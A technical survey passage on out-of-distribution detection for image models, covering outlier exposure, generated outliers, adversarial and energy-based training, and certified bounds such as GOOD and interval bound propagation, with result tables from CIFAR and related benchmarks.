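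The test data can overlap with the other sets too. Bitterwolf and colleagues left out a test on celebrity faces for CIFAR-100 because that dataset includes the classes "man" and "woman". Both CIFAR datasets are also subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, so outliers drawn from that collection share an origin with the CIFAR-100 test images, even after a builder removes every CIFAR image. With these outliers, a CIFAR-10 detector trained by outlier exposure accepted 26.1 percent of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 54.1 percent when the outliers came from OpenImages. The training differed in other details, but the shared origin probably explains part of the better result, and that advantage may be missing in deployment.

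Researchers can no longer use that collection in good conscience. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that its creators withdrew it after Birhane and Prabhu pointed out offensive and prejudicial images in it. Many published detectors had been trained on it, and as of 2022 no replacement had matched its results for CIFAR. An auditor comparing an older detector with a newer one should therefore check whether both were trained on the same outliers.

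### Generated outliers

A builder without a suitable collection of outliers can generate them, for example by sampling from the model itself. Contrastive divergence, a common way to train energy-based models, raises the energy of the model's samples and lowers that of the data. This corrects errors in regions that the model often samples, but a CIFAR-10 model practically never generates house numbers, so it gets practically no training examples of them. *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, Charpentier et al., 2021) found that energy-based models trained by this method or either of two others had no consistent advantage over normalizing flows.

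Most other methods aim for outliers just beyond the normal data. An early one used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns by competing with another network, to produce images near a classifier's decision boundary. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, this method raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%, and using real images then raised it to 97.2%.

Later methods start from a classifier's internal features. VOS (2022) fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and samples from its tails, without producing any images. Dream-OOD (2023) generates outlier images by perturbing the text representations that control a diffusion model, and NCIS (2024) replaces the simple perturbation with one based on a normalizing flow. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes the normal features closest to a decision boundary, pushes them across it and uses a diffusion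 model to turn the results into images. However, features pushed across a boundary between two classes may still be normal, because they may land in the neighbouring class.

#### Guided diffusion

*GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) directly steers Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, as it generates an image of a normal class such as a hen. At each denoising step, the method estimates the finished image, passes it to the classifier, computes the gradient of a measure of abnormality and shifts the image along that gradient. The two measures are the classifier's energy and the distance to the k-th nearest training example in feature space. Different step sizes give images ranging from slightly odd hens to near-abstract shapes, and about 23,000 of these images serve as outliers. (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein's 2020 certified detector, also called *GOOD*, is unrelated.)

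The normal data were 100 ImageNet classes, and the threshold was set to accept 95 percent of normal images. The share of outside images that passed fell from 48.7 percent without outliers in training to 17.7 percent. The generated images account for only part of this gain. With them and the usual energy score, 30.8 percent of outside images passed, compared with 33.9 percent for NCIS and 35.4 percent for BOOD. The rest of the gain comes from a new score that combines energy and feature distance, with weights that depend on how far the feature distances of the whole test set differ from normal ones. A filter that judges inputs one at a time has no such test set, and a few attacked inputs among many normal ones would hardly change the weights.

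#### Whether the gains carry over

Generated outliers can only cover the kinds of outside image that the generator can produce, so they help more on some datasets than others. On the Textures dataset, 63.8 percent of images passed the energy score without outliers, and between 44.8 and 54.0 percent passed with Dream-OOD, BOOD or NCIS. Only 12.9 percent passed a simple test of nearest-neighbour distance between features, which used no outliers. Gao and colleagues explain that Stable Diffusion has difficulty generating images with the features of this dataset.

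With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the paper's own method reduced the share of house numbers that passed as normal from 48.3 to 6.7 percent, but it reduced the share for Places only from 65.2 to 54.9 percent. A larger diffusion model gave no improvement on Places. Dream-OOD made detection worse on both, raising the shares to 58.8 and 70.9 percent.

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) tests a method called GCOS on outside inputs that closely resemble the normal data. GCOS finds directions in feature space along which a class hardly varies. It moves from the class average along such a direction until it reaches a point that is stranger than 95 percent of held-out normal examples but no stranger than 99 percent. The four tests use digits in the wrong colours, unfamiliar dog breeds, defective products and eye diseases absent from the training data. The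 table gives AUROCs in percent.

| Outliers used in training | Coloured digits | Dog breeds | Defects | Eye diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 88.4 | 94.9 | 69.7 |
| VOS | 94.7 | 99.3 | 80.4 | 70.5 |
| Dream-OOD | 96.0 | 79.0 | 94.7 | 73.4 |
| NCIS | 96.7 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 75.3 |
| GCOS | 99.5 | 99.6 | 95.6 | 79.2 |

NCIS and GCOS helped on all four tests, but VOS lowered the AUROC on defects by more than 14 points and Dream-OOD lowered it on dog breeds by more than 9. A builder could not have predicted these drops from the other tests, so a detector trained without outliers is worth keeping as a baseline. On eye diseases, even the best method puts about one pair in five in the wrong order.

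None of these tests includes an attacker, and energy guidance pushes images in the opposite direction from an into-distribution attack. To train on inputs like the attacker's, a builder can attack the outliers during training. This is possible with photographs and generated images, but the outliers of VOS and GCOS exist only as features, so they have no pixels to perturb within a budget.

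## Training a detector against the attack

Training a detector on attacked examples protects it only against the kind of attack used in training. In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, Pope and colleagues ran both attacks on Glow but trained it to withstand only the one that makes normal photographs look abnormal. They changed normal photographs by up to 8 colour levels to lower their likelihood, then trained Glow to give the changed photographs a high likelihood. Training on changed photographs alone worsened the average score of unchanged CIFAR-10 photographs from 3.4 to 4.7 bits per dimension. Training on equal numbers of changed and unchanged photographs, which they call hybrid adversarial training, worsened it only to 3.6.

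The hybrid model holds up well against the attack used in its training. With a budget of 8 levels, attacked photographs averaged 5.9 bits per dimension, compared with 2,000,000 under the plain model. A second hybrid Glow, trained on pictures of bedrooms, averaged 8.1 bits per dimension under attack with a budget of 32 levels, four times the training budget.

This reduces false alarms but does not address abnormal inputs that pass as normal. All the training images are normal, so the training does not include a search for outside images that score too well. Pope and colleagues show the attack on noise images only for models with ordinary training.

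### What this training does to a Gaussian

Their analysis of a simple model shows what such training changes. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian with mean μ and the same variance σ² in each of n directions, and measure the budget ε in units of σ. The attack that lowers the likelihood most moves each input straight away from the mean. Refitting the model to the attacked data leaves the mean in place and multiplies the variance by

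1 + α = 1 + (2√2·ε/n) · Γ((n+1)/2) / Γ(n/2) + ε²/n

where Γ is the gamma function. In high dimensions this is very close to (1 + ε/√n)², because nearly all inputs lie about √n standard deviations from the mean and the attack moves them out to √n + ε. In 3,072 dimensions, a budget of 5.5 makes the variance 21 percent larger. The same attack then lowers the log-likelihood of a typical input by 265 nats instead of 320. Further rounds, each of which attacks the already attacked data, widen the Gaussian more. Pope and colleagues prove that with enough rounds the loss falls below any chosen value with high probability.

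The model becomes robust in this sense because it becomes flatter. A model that gave every input the same density would be perfectly robust by this measure, and useless as a detector. In the Gaussian case, one can show that detection does not improve at all, although Pope and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. If s is the standard deviation the model has learned, then

log p(x) = −‖x − μ‖² / (2s²) − n·log s + constant

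For any s, inputs closer to the mean score higher, so all these models rank inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC. The best into-distribution attack also moves an input straight towards the mean for any s, so the attacked AUROC is the same too. If the builder sets the threshold to accept 95 percent of normal inputs, the detector accepts the same ball of inputs before and after training. For example, an attacker with a budget of 5.5 can move an outside input from a distance of 60 from the mean to 54.5. This is less than the typical normal distance of 55.4, so the input passes under both models.

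A real flow has different variances in different directions, so its ranking can change. The attack on normal photographs mostly uses directions in which the data hardly vary, and training widens the model there. An into-distribution attack would then gain less likelihood by smoothing fine detail, but unusual detail would also lower the likelihood of outside images less before the attack. One would have to attack outside images under the hybrid model to find out which effect is larger.

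*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches around each photograph for a change that raises its energy, then trains the classifier to lower the energy of the changed photograph. The trained classifier correctly labels 68.76% of CIFAR-10 photographs under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. But the method searches only around normal photographs, so it does not look for low energies around photographs of house numbers.

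### Lowering the worst score near each outlier

To resist the into-distribution attack, training has to lower the highest score that an attacker can reach from an outside input. Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU classifiers become certain far from the data, proposed an objective of this kind called ACET. As Lyons Keenan and colleagues write it, training minimises

E_in[CE(f(x), y)] + λ · E_out[max CE(f(x′ + δ), U) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

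CE is the cross-entropy, f(x) is the vector of predicted class probabilities, and U is the uniform distribution over classes. Without the maximum, this objective is outlier exposure. With the maximum, each training step first uses PGD to move the outlier x′ to the point within the budget where the classifier is most confident, then updates the weights to lower the confidence at that point.

A linear score w·x shows what the maximum changes. With an L∞ budget, the highest score within reach of x′ is

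w·x′ + ε · Σ|wᵢ|

so training on attacked outliers penalises detectors that add up many small clues. Suppose normal images are 5 levels brighter than outside ones in 3,071 of their 3,072 values and 100 levels brighter in the remaining one. If a detector adds up all the values, the two kinds of image differ by 15,455 levels, but an attacker who may change each value by 8 levels can add 24,576. If the detector uses only the last value, the difference is 100 and the attacker can add 8. When the values are noisy, the first detector may well be better on unattacked images, so robustness can cost ordinary detection performance.

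One could apply the same idea to a density model by adding the average of max log p(x′ + δ) to the loss, but this term needs a lower limit. The classifier's cross-entropy against equal probabilities reaches its minimum when the classifier gives every class the same probability. Log-likelihood has no minimum, so a density model could keep reducing its loss by making outliers less likely, even if photographs also became less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on outliers with a margin loss, which avoids this because it is zero once the gap between the log-likelihoods of photographs and outliers is large enough.

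### Energy-based training as a search for overrated inputs

Energy-based models learn from a similar contest, which follows directly from maximum likelihood. Since p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, the log-likelihood is −E(x) − log Z. Let ∇ be the gradient with respect to the network's weights. Differentiating the integral Z gives

∇ log Z = −(1/Z) · ∫ exp(−E(x′)) · ∇E(x′) dx′ = −E_model[∇E(x′)]

where the last expectation is over inputs x′ drawn from the model itself. Therefore

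∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x) + E_model[∇E(x′)]

An update along this gradient lowers the energy of a training example and raises the energy of the model's own samples. Averaged over the data, the gradient is

∫ (p(x) − p_data(x)) · ∇E(x) dx

so training pushes the energy up wherever the model's density exceeds the data's, and down wherever it falls short. Drawing samples from the model is a way to find the inputs it overrates.

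Exact sampling would still miss many of them, because it visits each region in proportion to its total probability and so practically never reaches the house numbers that a CIFAR-10 model overrates. In practice, the samplers are far from exact. The usual method is Langevin dynamics, which starts from noise and repeats the step

x ← x − (λ/2) · ∇ₓE(x) + noise of variance λ

with the gradient now taken with respect to the input. It would need a very large number of steps to produce true samples, and most training runs stop early. The result then depends on where the search started and which high-density region was nearby. For learning a density this is a flaw, but for finding attackable inputs it helps. A search that starts at a house number and moves uphill can find a nearby spike of high density even if the spike has almost no volume.

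#### When the network learns to defeat the search

Changing the energy also changes which samples the search finds. Du, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model*, point out that the full gradient of contrastive divergence has a term for this effect, which most implementations ignore. They found that without it, the network often learns an energy landscape that is hard to sample from. Overrated inputs can then go uncorrected because the search no longer reaches them. They add a loss, backpropagated through the last sampling step, that rewards samples for having low energy and for differing from one another.

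PGD can fail in the same way. In *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, Yin, Li and Rohde trained a network to distinguish photographs of faces from attacked outliers. Within a few hundred updates, it separated them with 100% accuracy. But the outliers had moved only a small fraction of the distance the attack's steps allowed, and they showed no features of faces. The network had found a few low-level differences that gave the attack no useful gradient. Penalising large gradients of the output solved the problem.

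This detector would look robust from its training loss alone, so it helps to record how far the training attack moves its outliers and to test the finished detector with a different attack.

### PGD from real images instead of Langevin from noise

Yin, Li and Rohde replace sampling with the into-distribution attack. Their network outputs D(x) = 1/(1 + exp(E(x))), which is high for low-energy inputs, and training maximises

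E_in[log D(x)] + E_out[min log(1 − D(x′ + δ))]

where the minimum is over the attacker's changes δ. They compare this with Langevin training in detail. The random noise in Langevin dynamics helps the search escape from local peaks. PGD has no such noise, so it depends on varied starting images, and they use 80 Million Tiny Images for CIFAR-10. In PGD, each step has a fixed length, so K steps of length λ move an image by at most λK. Langevin steps grow and shrink with the gradient, which can make training unstable.

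Their loss is also more stable than maximum likelihood. Its gradient has the same two terms, but the data term is multiplied by 1 − D(x) and the outlier term by D(x), so an input that the network already classifies correctly with near certainty hardly affects the weights. When they combined PGD with the ordinary energy-based gradient instead, the gap between the two energies grew until it overflowed, even at a learning rate of one millionth.

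In a two-dimensional experiment, the normal data formed a cluster in the middle of a square. When the outliers started from all over the square, training removed every false peak outside the cluster. When they all started in the lower left corner, false peaks remained elsewhere, because no attacked outlier reached them.

#### What the ideal solution would be

The training attack has no fixed budget, only a limited number of steps. For an attacker who can go anywhere, a short argument gives the best possible D. Let M be the highest value of D. The attacker moves every outlier to a point where D equals M, and D is at most M on the data, so the objective is at most

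log M + log(1 − M) ≤ −log 4

with equality only if M = ½ and D is ½ on all the data. Elsewhere D can be anything up to ½. The optimal network therefore learns at most where normal data can occur, and nothing about how common each kind is. *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (2025) points out that such a model cannot tell common normal inputs from rare ones. A detector doesn't need to if, as Zhang and colleagues argue, normal and outside images do not overlap.

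A D equal to ½ everywhere is also optimal, but it detects nothing. An attacker without limits can turn any outlier into a real photograph, which a detector should not reject. Training produces useful detectors only because the actual attack stops before it gets that far. In the two-dimensional experiment, the trained D was already quite flat, with plotted values between about 0.497 and 0.498. The number of attack steps therefore matters for detection, even though Yin, Li and Rohde chose it for the quality of the generated images.

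### Results under attack

Yin, Li and Rohde compared their network with outlier exposure, JEM and RATIO. JEM treats a classifier's logits as energies and trains them with Langevin sampling from noise. RATIO, by Augustin and colleagues, uses the ACET objective but also attacks the normal photographs. The comparison used CIFAR-10 as the normal data and AutoAttack as the attack. The L2 budget was 1.0 with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that changes each value by about 4.6 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Each cell gives the AUROC in percent before and after the attack on the outside images.

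| Training | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 99.4 / 0.6 | 91.4 / 2.7 | 89.8 / 1.5 | 99.5 / 43.1 |
| JEM | 89.3 / 7.3 | 87.6 / 19.2 | 86.7 / 21.2 | 11.8 / 2.5 |
| RATIO | 96.5 / 81.3 | 91.6 / 73.0 | 91.3 / 73.5 | 99.9 / 99.8 |
| Yin, Li and Rohde | 93.0 / 81.6 | 88.3 / 70.3 | 89.7 / 71.2 | 100 / 100 |

The two methods that attack real outliers during training keep most of their AUROC under attack, while the other two lose nearly all of it on images of house numbers. Outlier exposure and RATIO use the same outliers, so the choice of images cannot explain the difference. The last method also needs no class labels, so it suits a plain filter.

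JEM's result on noise looks odd because the test scored inputs by the classifier's confidence, while JEM's training starts from noise and raises the energy of the samples it finds. Raising an input's energy does not necessarily lower the classifier's confidence in it. The table is therefore weak evidence of how well JEM's energy would work as a score.

#### Better images without better detection

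*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with a robust classifier. The combined method, DAT, starts from a classifier trained with ordinary adversarial training and adds the energy loss on attacked outliers. For CIFAR-10, the attack takes up to 40 steps of length 0.1, so it can move an outlier by an L2 distance of up to 4, four times the budget in the detection test. Each update with the added loss takes about 4.7 times as much computation as an ordinary adversarial training update, but the added stage is short and increases total computation by only 41 percent.

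The table compares three ways of training the same kind of network. The second column gives the accuracy on unattacked photographs. The last two columns give AUROCs in percent before and after an into-distribution attack with an L2 budget of 1.0, again with confidence as the score. "Other CIFAR" is CIFAR-100 when CIFAR-10 is normal, and CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-100 is normal.

| Normal data and training | Accuracy | Other CIFAR | House numbers |
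|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust classifier only | 92.4 | 87.6 / 63.6 | 96.3 / 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, DAT | 91.9 | 87.1 / 64.8 | 96.1 / 83.3 |
| CIFAR-10, RATIO | 92.2 | 91.6 / 75.2 | 98.4 / 91.3 |
| CIFAR-100, robust classifier only | 72.2 | 74.3 / 40.9 | 87.0 / 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100, DAT | 65.8 | 70.3 / 51.5 | 82.7 / 58.2 |
| CIFAR-100, RATIO | 71.6 | 73.2 / 38.0 | 84.4 / 43.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier already resists the attack fairly well without any outliers, and DAT adds almost nothing. DAT's generated images improved greatly, though. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much they differ from real images, fell from 28.4 to 9.1. Yin, Zhang and colleagues conclude that their loss suits generation and RATIO's suits detection. Their CIFAR-100 results do not fit this well, since RATIO does slightly worse there than the classifier trained without outliers. DAT gains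 about 10 points under attack but loses 4 on unattacked images and more than 6 points of accuracy. One possible reason is that a web collection contains more images resembling the normal data when there are 100 normal classes instead of 10.

With ImageNet as the normal data, the smallest DAT network did worse than the robust classifier on all three kinds of outside image tested, both before and after the attack. Its accuracy fell from 64.9% to 61.3%, and doubling the number of attack steps in training to get better images lowered it to 56.0%.

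The choice of score also matters for DAT. On CIFAR-10, the energy detects attacked noise with an AUROC of 99.8%, compared with 82.6% for the confidence. On attacked house numbers, the energy reaches only 60.5% and the confidence 83.3%. An attacker who can choose between the two kinds of input would pick the one the detector detects less well.

### Protecting both sides at once

ACET attacks only the outliers during training, so an attacker can still cause false alarms by altering normal photographs. ATOM, which adds an extra class for outliers and attacks some of them during training, has the same gap. RATIO and ALOE close it by attacking both the normal photographs and the outliers. They use the same objective, but RATIO has an L2 budget and ALOE has an L∞ budget. ATD instead trains a separate network on the features of a robust classifier, together with a generator that supplies additional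 outliers.

HALO, the method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, starts from the TRADES loss:

E_in[CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x), f(x + δ))]

The first term penalises a wrong class on the unattacked photograph, and the second penalises a prediction that changes after the attack. Lyons Keenan and colleagues apply this reasoning to deciding whether a photograph is normal or an outlier. One part of their loss penalises wrong decisions on unattacked inputs, and another penalises decisions that an attack can change, for both normal photographs and outliers. Separate weights let the builder favour, for example, resistance to into-distribution attacks over accuracy.

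They also use a trick from an earlier defence for classifiers. Adversarial training tends to keep predictions constant well beyond the budget, which reduces accuracy. The earlier defence doubles the attack's change δ and trains the network to give x + 2δ the label that an ordinary, non-robust classifier gives to x + δ. The network then learns to be stable within the budget without being too stable outside it.

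On the OpenOOD benchmark, HALO beats the next best method's average AUROC by 3.15 points on unattacked images, 6.79 under the into-distribution attack, 8.99 under the opposite attack, and 5.44 under both together. With a budget of 8 levels, HALO's average AUROC under the into-distribution attack is about 80%, compared with about 60% for the TRADES classifier, which was trained without outliers.

### How far the results depend on the outliers and the attack

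RATIO, DAT and the method of Yin, Li and Rohde all used 80 Million Tiny Images as the source of outliers for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 was drawn from the same collection, which may inflate their results on it, as with ordinary outlier exposure, but cannot explain their results on house numbers. The DAT experiments show that much of the resistance on house numbers comes from adversarial training on normal photographs, without any outliers.

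Yin, Zhang and colleagues also trained DAT by starting the attack from random noise. This required steps four times as long, and up to 105 of them, because noise is further from photographs than other images are. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.1%, and the images were somewhat worse. They report no detection results for this version, so it is unclear whether a detector needs real outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) instead use synthetic outliers adversarially to regularise a classifier's energy.

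The evidence on stronger attacks is uneven. HALO held up against the longer, transferred and gradient-free attacks described earlier, and RATIO and the network of Yin, Li and Rohde withstood the four attacks in AutoAttack. But RATIO's AUROC on attacked house numbers is 81.3% in one comparison and 91.3% in the other. Its AUROC without an attack also differs, at 96.5% and 98.4%, so the two papers probably tested different networks, and it is unclear how much of the 10-point gap under attack is due to a weaker attack.

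## Proving an upper limit on the score an attacker can reach

To rule out every attack within the budget, an auditor needs a certificate, a number that the score provably never exceeds at any input within ε of the starting input. If this number is below the detector's threshold, no attacker with that budget can get the starting input accepted.

The guaranteed AUROC is the AUROC computed with each outside input's score replaced by its certified upper limit. The AUROC under the best possible attack lies between the guaranteed AUROC and the AUROC under any attack anyone has run. A detector without a certificate has a guaranteed AUROC of 0 because nobody has proved a limit on its scores, though attacks on it may still fail.

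### Passing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in a network's calculation with an interval that is certain to contain it. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one score:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

score = h₁ − h₂

The detector accepts scores above 0, and the attacker may change each input by up to 0.1.

| Quantity | Value without an attack | Interval |
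|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| h₂ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Score | −0.3 | −0.7 to 0.1 |

To find the top of an interval, one multiplies each positive weight by the top of its input's interval and each negative weight by the bottom. For the bottom, one does the reverse. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input rises, so one can apply it to both ends. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

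In this example the upper limit is 0.1, so the certificate fails. But no attack can succeed, because both neurons stay active over the whole range and the score is 0.5 − 2x₂, which is at most −0.1. The limit is too high because interval propagation bounds each neuron separately, even though they share an input. It combines h₁ = 0.4, which requires x₁ = 0.7, with h₂ = 0.3, which requires x₁ = 0.5. With a budget of 0.05, the upper limit is −0.1 and the certificate succeeds.

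In a deep network this looseness grows from layer to layer, so the intervals of an ordinarily trained network are usually too wide to prove a useful limit. Developers therefore include the limit in the training loss, so that training favors weights that keep the intervals narrow.

### A proved lower limit for normal inputs

Condessa and Kolter used this method to protect a variational autoencoder against the out-of-distribution attack, which makes normal images look abnormal. They start with an interval of width 2ε for each pixel and pass it through the encoder, which gives intervals for the mean and variance of each of 50 code values. Combined with a draw of random noise, these give intervals for the code, which the decoder turns into intervals for the rebuilt image. The largest possible reconstruction error and the largest possible KL term then give a lower limit on the ELBO, and therefore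 on the log-likelihood, which the ELBO never exceeds. Training maximises this limit instead of the ELBO.

On ten sample digits, an attack with a budget of 0.1 of the brightness range lowered the plain model's ELBO from −28.3 to −114.0. The ELBO of a model trained with the same budget fell only from −41.3 to −50.1. The next table gives averages over the test images.

| Training budget | Digits: ELBO | Digits: proved limit | CIFAR-10: ELBO | CIFAR-10: proved limit |
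|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −28.4 | none | −76.1 | none |
| 0.01 | −32.4 | −36.1 | −92.7 | −111.6 |
| 0.1 | −43.4 | −54.5 | −138.6 | −296.5 |

The more robust models achieve lower likelihoods and generate blurrier images. The ELBO averages over random noise, but the training algorithm draws this noise only once for each image, so the proved limit is strictly an estimate unless the detector computes its score with the same draws.

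The formulas in *Provably robust deep generative models* give incorrect bounds if implemented literally. The paper takes the ends of the encoder's output interval to be its outputs for two images, one with every pixel lowered by ε and one with every pixel raised by ε. In the two-neuron example, both images give h₁ = 0.2, although h₁ can be anything from 0 to 0.4. An implementation has to compute the intervals layer by layer instead. The paper's final formula also adds the smallest squared error where it should subtract the largest.

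### Why the limit does not simply reverse

Against an into-distribution attack, one needs an upper limit on the score around an outside input. An upper limit on the ELBO does not limit the likelihood, because

log p(x) − ELBO(x) = KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

where p(z|x) is the correct distribution of codes for x. This gap is never negative, and it may be large for unfamiliar inputs, which the encoder has not learned to handle. If the detector compares the ELBO itself with a threshold, a limit on the ELBO is enough. If it uses a more accurate estimate of the likelihood, an attacked input could pass despite the certificate.

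The next difficulty is in the formulas. The squared error and the KL term are both convex, so their largest values over an interval are always at one of its ends. The lower limit on the ELBO needs only these largest values. An upper limit needs the smallest ones, which can lie inside the interval, but the formulas that Condessa and Kolter give for this side also use only the ends. If a difference v can be anything from −1 to 2, their formula gives 1 as the smallest value of v², when it is 0. The correct value for an interval from a to b is

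max(a, −b, 0)²

For a pixel x whose reconstruction lies between g_low and g_high, the smallest squared error is therefore

max(x − ε − g_high, g_low − x − ε, 0)²

The KL term for a code value with mean m and variance s is ½(m² + s − log s − 1). The part s − log s is smallest at s = 1, where it equals 1. If s can be anything from 0.5 to 2, the ends give 1.19 and 1.31, and both are too high. The correct lower limit is

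½ · (max(m_low, −m_high, 0)² + s* − log s* − 1)

where s* is the point of the variance interval closest to 1. The uncorrected formulas overstate the smallest error and the smallest KL term, so they would give an upper limit on the ELBO that is too low, and the certificate would be false. The published results do not depend on them.

Even the corrected limit can be useless when the intervals are wide. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.9, the budget is 0.1, and the reconstruction lies between 0.2 and 0.7. The error is then at least 0.1² = 0.01. If the reconstruction interval widens to reach 0.8, the smallest error is zero. Once this happens for every pixel, and the KL term can reach zero too, the upper limit on the ELBO becomes

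−(D/2) · log(2πσ₀²)

where D is the number of pixel values and σ₀² is the decoder's fixed variance. No image of any kind can score higher than this, so the limit contains no information about the starting input.

Training on the upper limit can also get stuck, because once a pixel's smallest error is zero, its gradient is also zero and gives no signal to narrow the interval. The lower limit does not have this problem, because it keeps getting worse as the intervals widen. Training on the upper limit would probably have to start with a budget of zero and increase it slowly.

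### A limit from Gaussian mixtures

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, avoided these problems by using a simpler density. They note that there is no direct way to control the likelihood of autoencoders and flows far from the training data. A mixture of Gaussians can be controlled:

p_in(x) = Σ α_k · exp(−d(x, μ_k)² / (2σ_k²))

The μ_k are the centres of the Gaussians, the α_k are their weights, and d is a distance. If the attacker can move x by at most R, the triangle inequality keeps the result at least d(x, μ_k) − R from each centre. Therefore

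p_in(x + δ) ≤ Σ α_k · exp(−max(d(x, μ_k) − R, 0)² / (2σ_k²))

This bound is already a certificate for a detector that uses the likelihood. With a single Gaussian, the bound is exact because the best attack moves straight towards the centre. With several Gaussians, it is looser because it is calculated as if the attacker could approach all the centres at once.

Meinke and Hein combine two such mixtures, one for normal data and one for outliers, with an ordinary classifier. Where the outlier mixture is much denser, the combined model gives all classes nearly equal probability. Let b be the upper limit on p_in within the ball divided by the lower limit on the outlier density. If both kinds of input are equally common and there are M classes, the confidence anywhere in the ball is at most

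(1 + M·b) / (M · (1 + b))

With ten classes, the upper limit on confidence is 10.9% if b is 0.01 and 55% if b is 1. Training also keeps the outlier Gaussians at least twice as wide as the normal ones. The wider Gaussians therefore dominate far from all the data, and the confidence provably tends to 1/M, where M is the number of classes. This prevents the classifier from growing more certain far from the data, as Hein and colleagues had proved ReLU classifiers do.

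To test the certificate, they took 200 images of uniform noise and found the largest ball around each in which their CIFAR-10 model's confidence provably stays below 11%. They then attacked other detectors within the same balls. For the detector trained with outlier exposure, the attack raised the confidence on every noise image above the median for photographs, and the AUROC was 0.0%. ACET, which attacks outliers during training, kept an AUROC of 99.9% but provides no proven limit on confidence.

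This guarantee does not carry over to budgets in colour levels. The distance d divides the change in each direction by the data's standard deviation in that direction, or by a set minimum if the deviation is smaller. A change in a direction where photographs hardly vary can therefore count up to 1,000 times as much as an equal change in the direction where they vary most. This makes the certified ball thinnest in the low-variance directions, which a likelihood attack uses most. When Bitterwolf and colleagues converted the guarantee to a fixed L∞ budget, it gave no useful bound even for uniform noise.

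### GOOD: certifying low confidence around outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues' own 2020 method, called GOOD for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection, applies interval bound propagation to a classifier and uses its confidence as the detector's score. For each pair of classes k and l, it computes an upper limit u_kl on how far logit k can exceed logit l within the budget. The confidence is then at most the largest value, over all k, of

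1 / Σ exp(−u_kl)

where the sum runs over all classes l and u_kk is zero. For example, if none of ten logits can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 23%. The method bounds the difference between two logits directly in the last layer. Subtracting separate intervals would be looser, since both logits depend on the same hidden values.

Training adds a loss for each outlier, log(u²/2 + 1), where u is the largest of the limits u_kl. The logarithm is necessary because early in training u can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss. The outliers were 50 million web pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. Bitterwolf and colleagues had removed the CIFAR images, but the set still contained other pictures of CIFAR-10's classes. Training a network to have low confidence everywhere around such pictures also makes it less confident on normal photographs. They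 therefore trained several versions, such as GOOD80, which applies the worst-case loss to the 80 percent of outliers in each batch with the lowest limits, and an ordinary loss without an attack to the rest.

The table shows results with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, CIFAR-100 as the outside data, and a budget of 0.01 of the brightness range, or about 2.5 colour levels. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns are AUROCs.

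| Training | Accuracy | Unattacked | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 91.6 | 93.0 | 23.3 | 0 |
| ACET | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0 |
| GOOD20 | 88.5 | 90.3 | 32.4 | 11.8 |
| GOOD60 | 90.2 | 88.6 | 42.6 | 34.9 |
| GOOD80 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD90 | 90.2 | 81.7 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
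| GOOD95 | 90.4 | 80.3 | 52.0 | 50.8 |
| GOOD100 | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

GOOD80 is provably better under attack than outlier exposure, because its AUROC is guaranteed to be at least 42.3%, while an actual attack reduced outlier exposure's AUROC to 11.0%. But 42.3% is still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Only GOOD95 and GOOD100 have guarantees above 50%, and both have a lower AUROC than GOOD80 on unattacked images.

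ACET did better than every version of GOOD under the attacks that Bitterwolf and colleagues ran, but its true worst case could be anywhere from 0 to 74.5%. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) later retrained ACET with a different network and different outliers in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. Its AUROC under attack on the same pair of datasets was 4.0%. They found that the training is inconsistent and sometimes produces almost no robustness.

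GOOD hardly reduces the classifier's accuracy, which is unusual for certified training. Interval training that certifies correct labels around normal photographs reached only 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2 levels. GOOD requires the classifier's output to be nearly constant only around outliers, so the output can still change sharply in response to small changes in normal photographs.

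#### Why house numbers are easier to certify

The guarantees are much stronger when house numbers are the normal data, even though the budget is three times as large. The table uses GOOD80 for CIFAR-10 and GOOD100 for house numbers and handwritten digits.

| Normal data (budget) | Outside data | Outlier exposure, attacked | ACET, attacked | GOOD, unattacked | GOOD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
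| CIFAR-10 (0.01) | CIFAR-100 | 11.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 | 42.3 |
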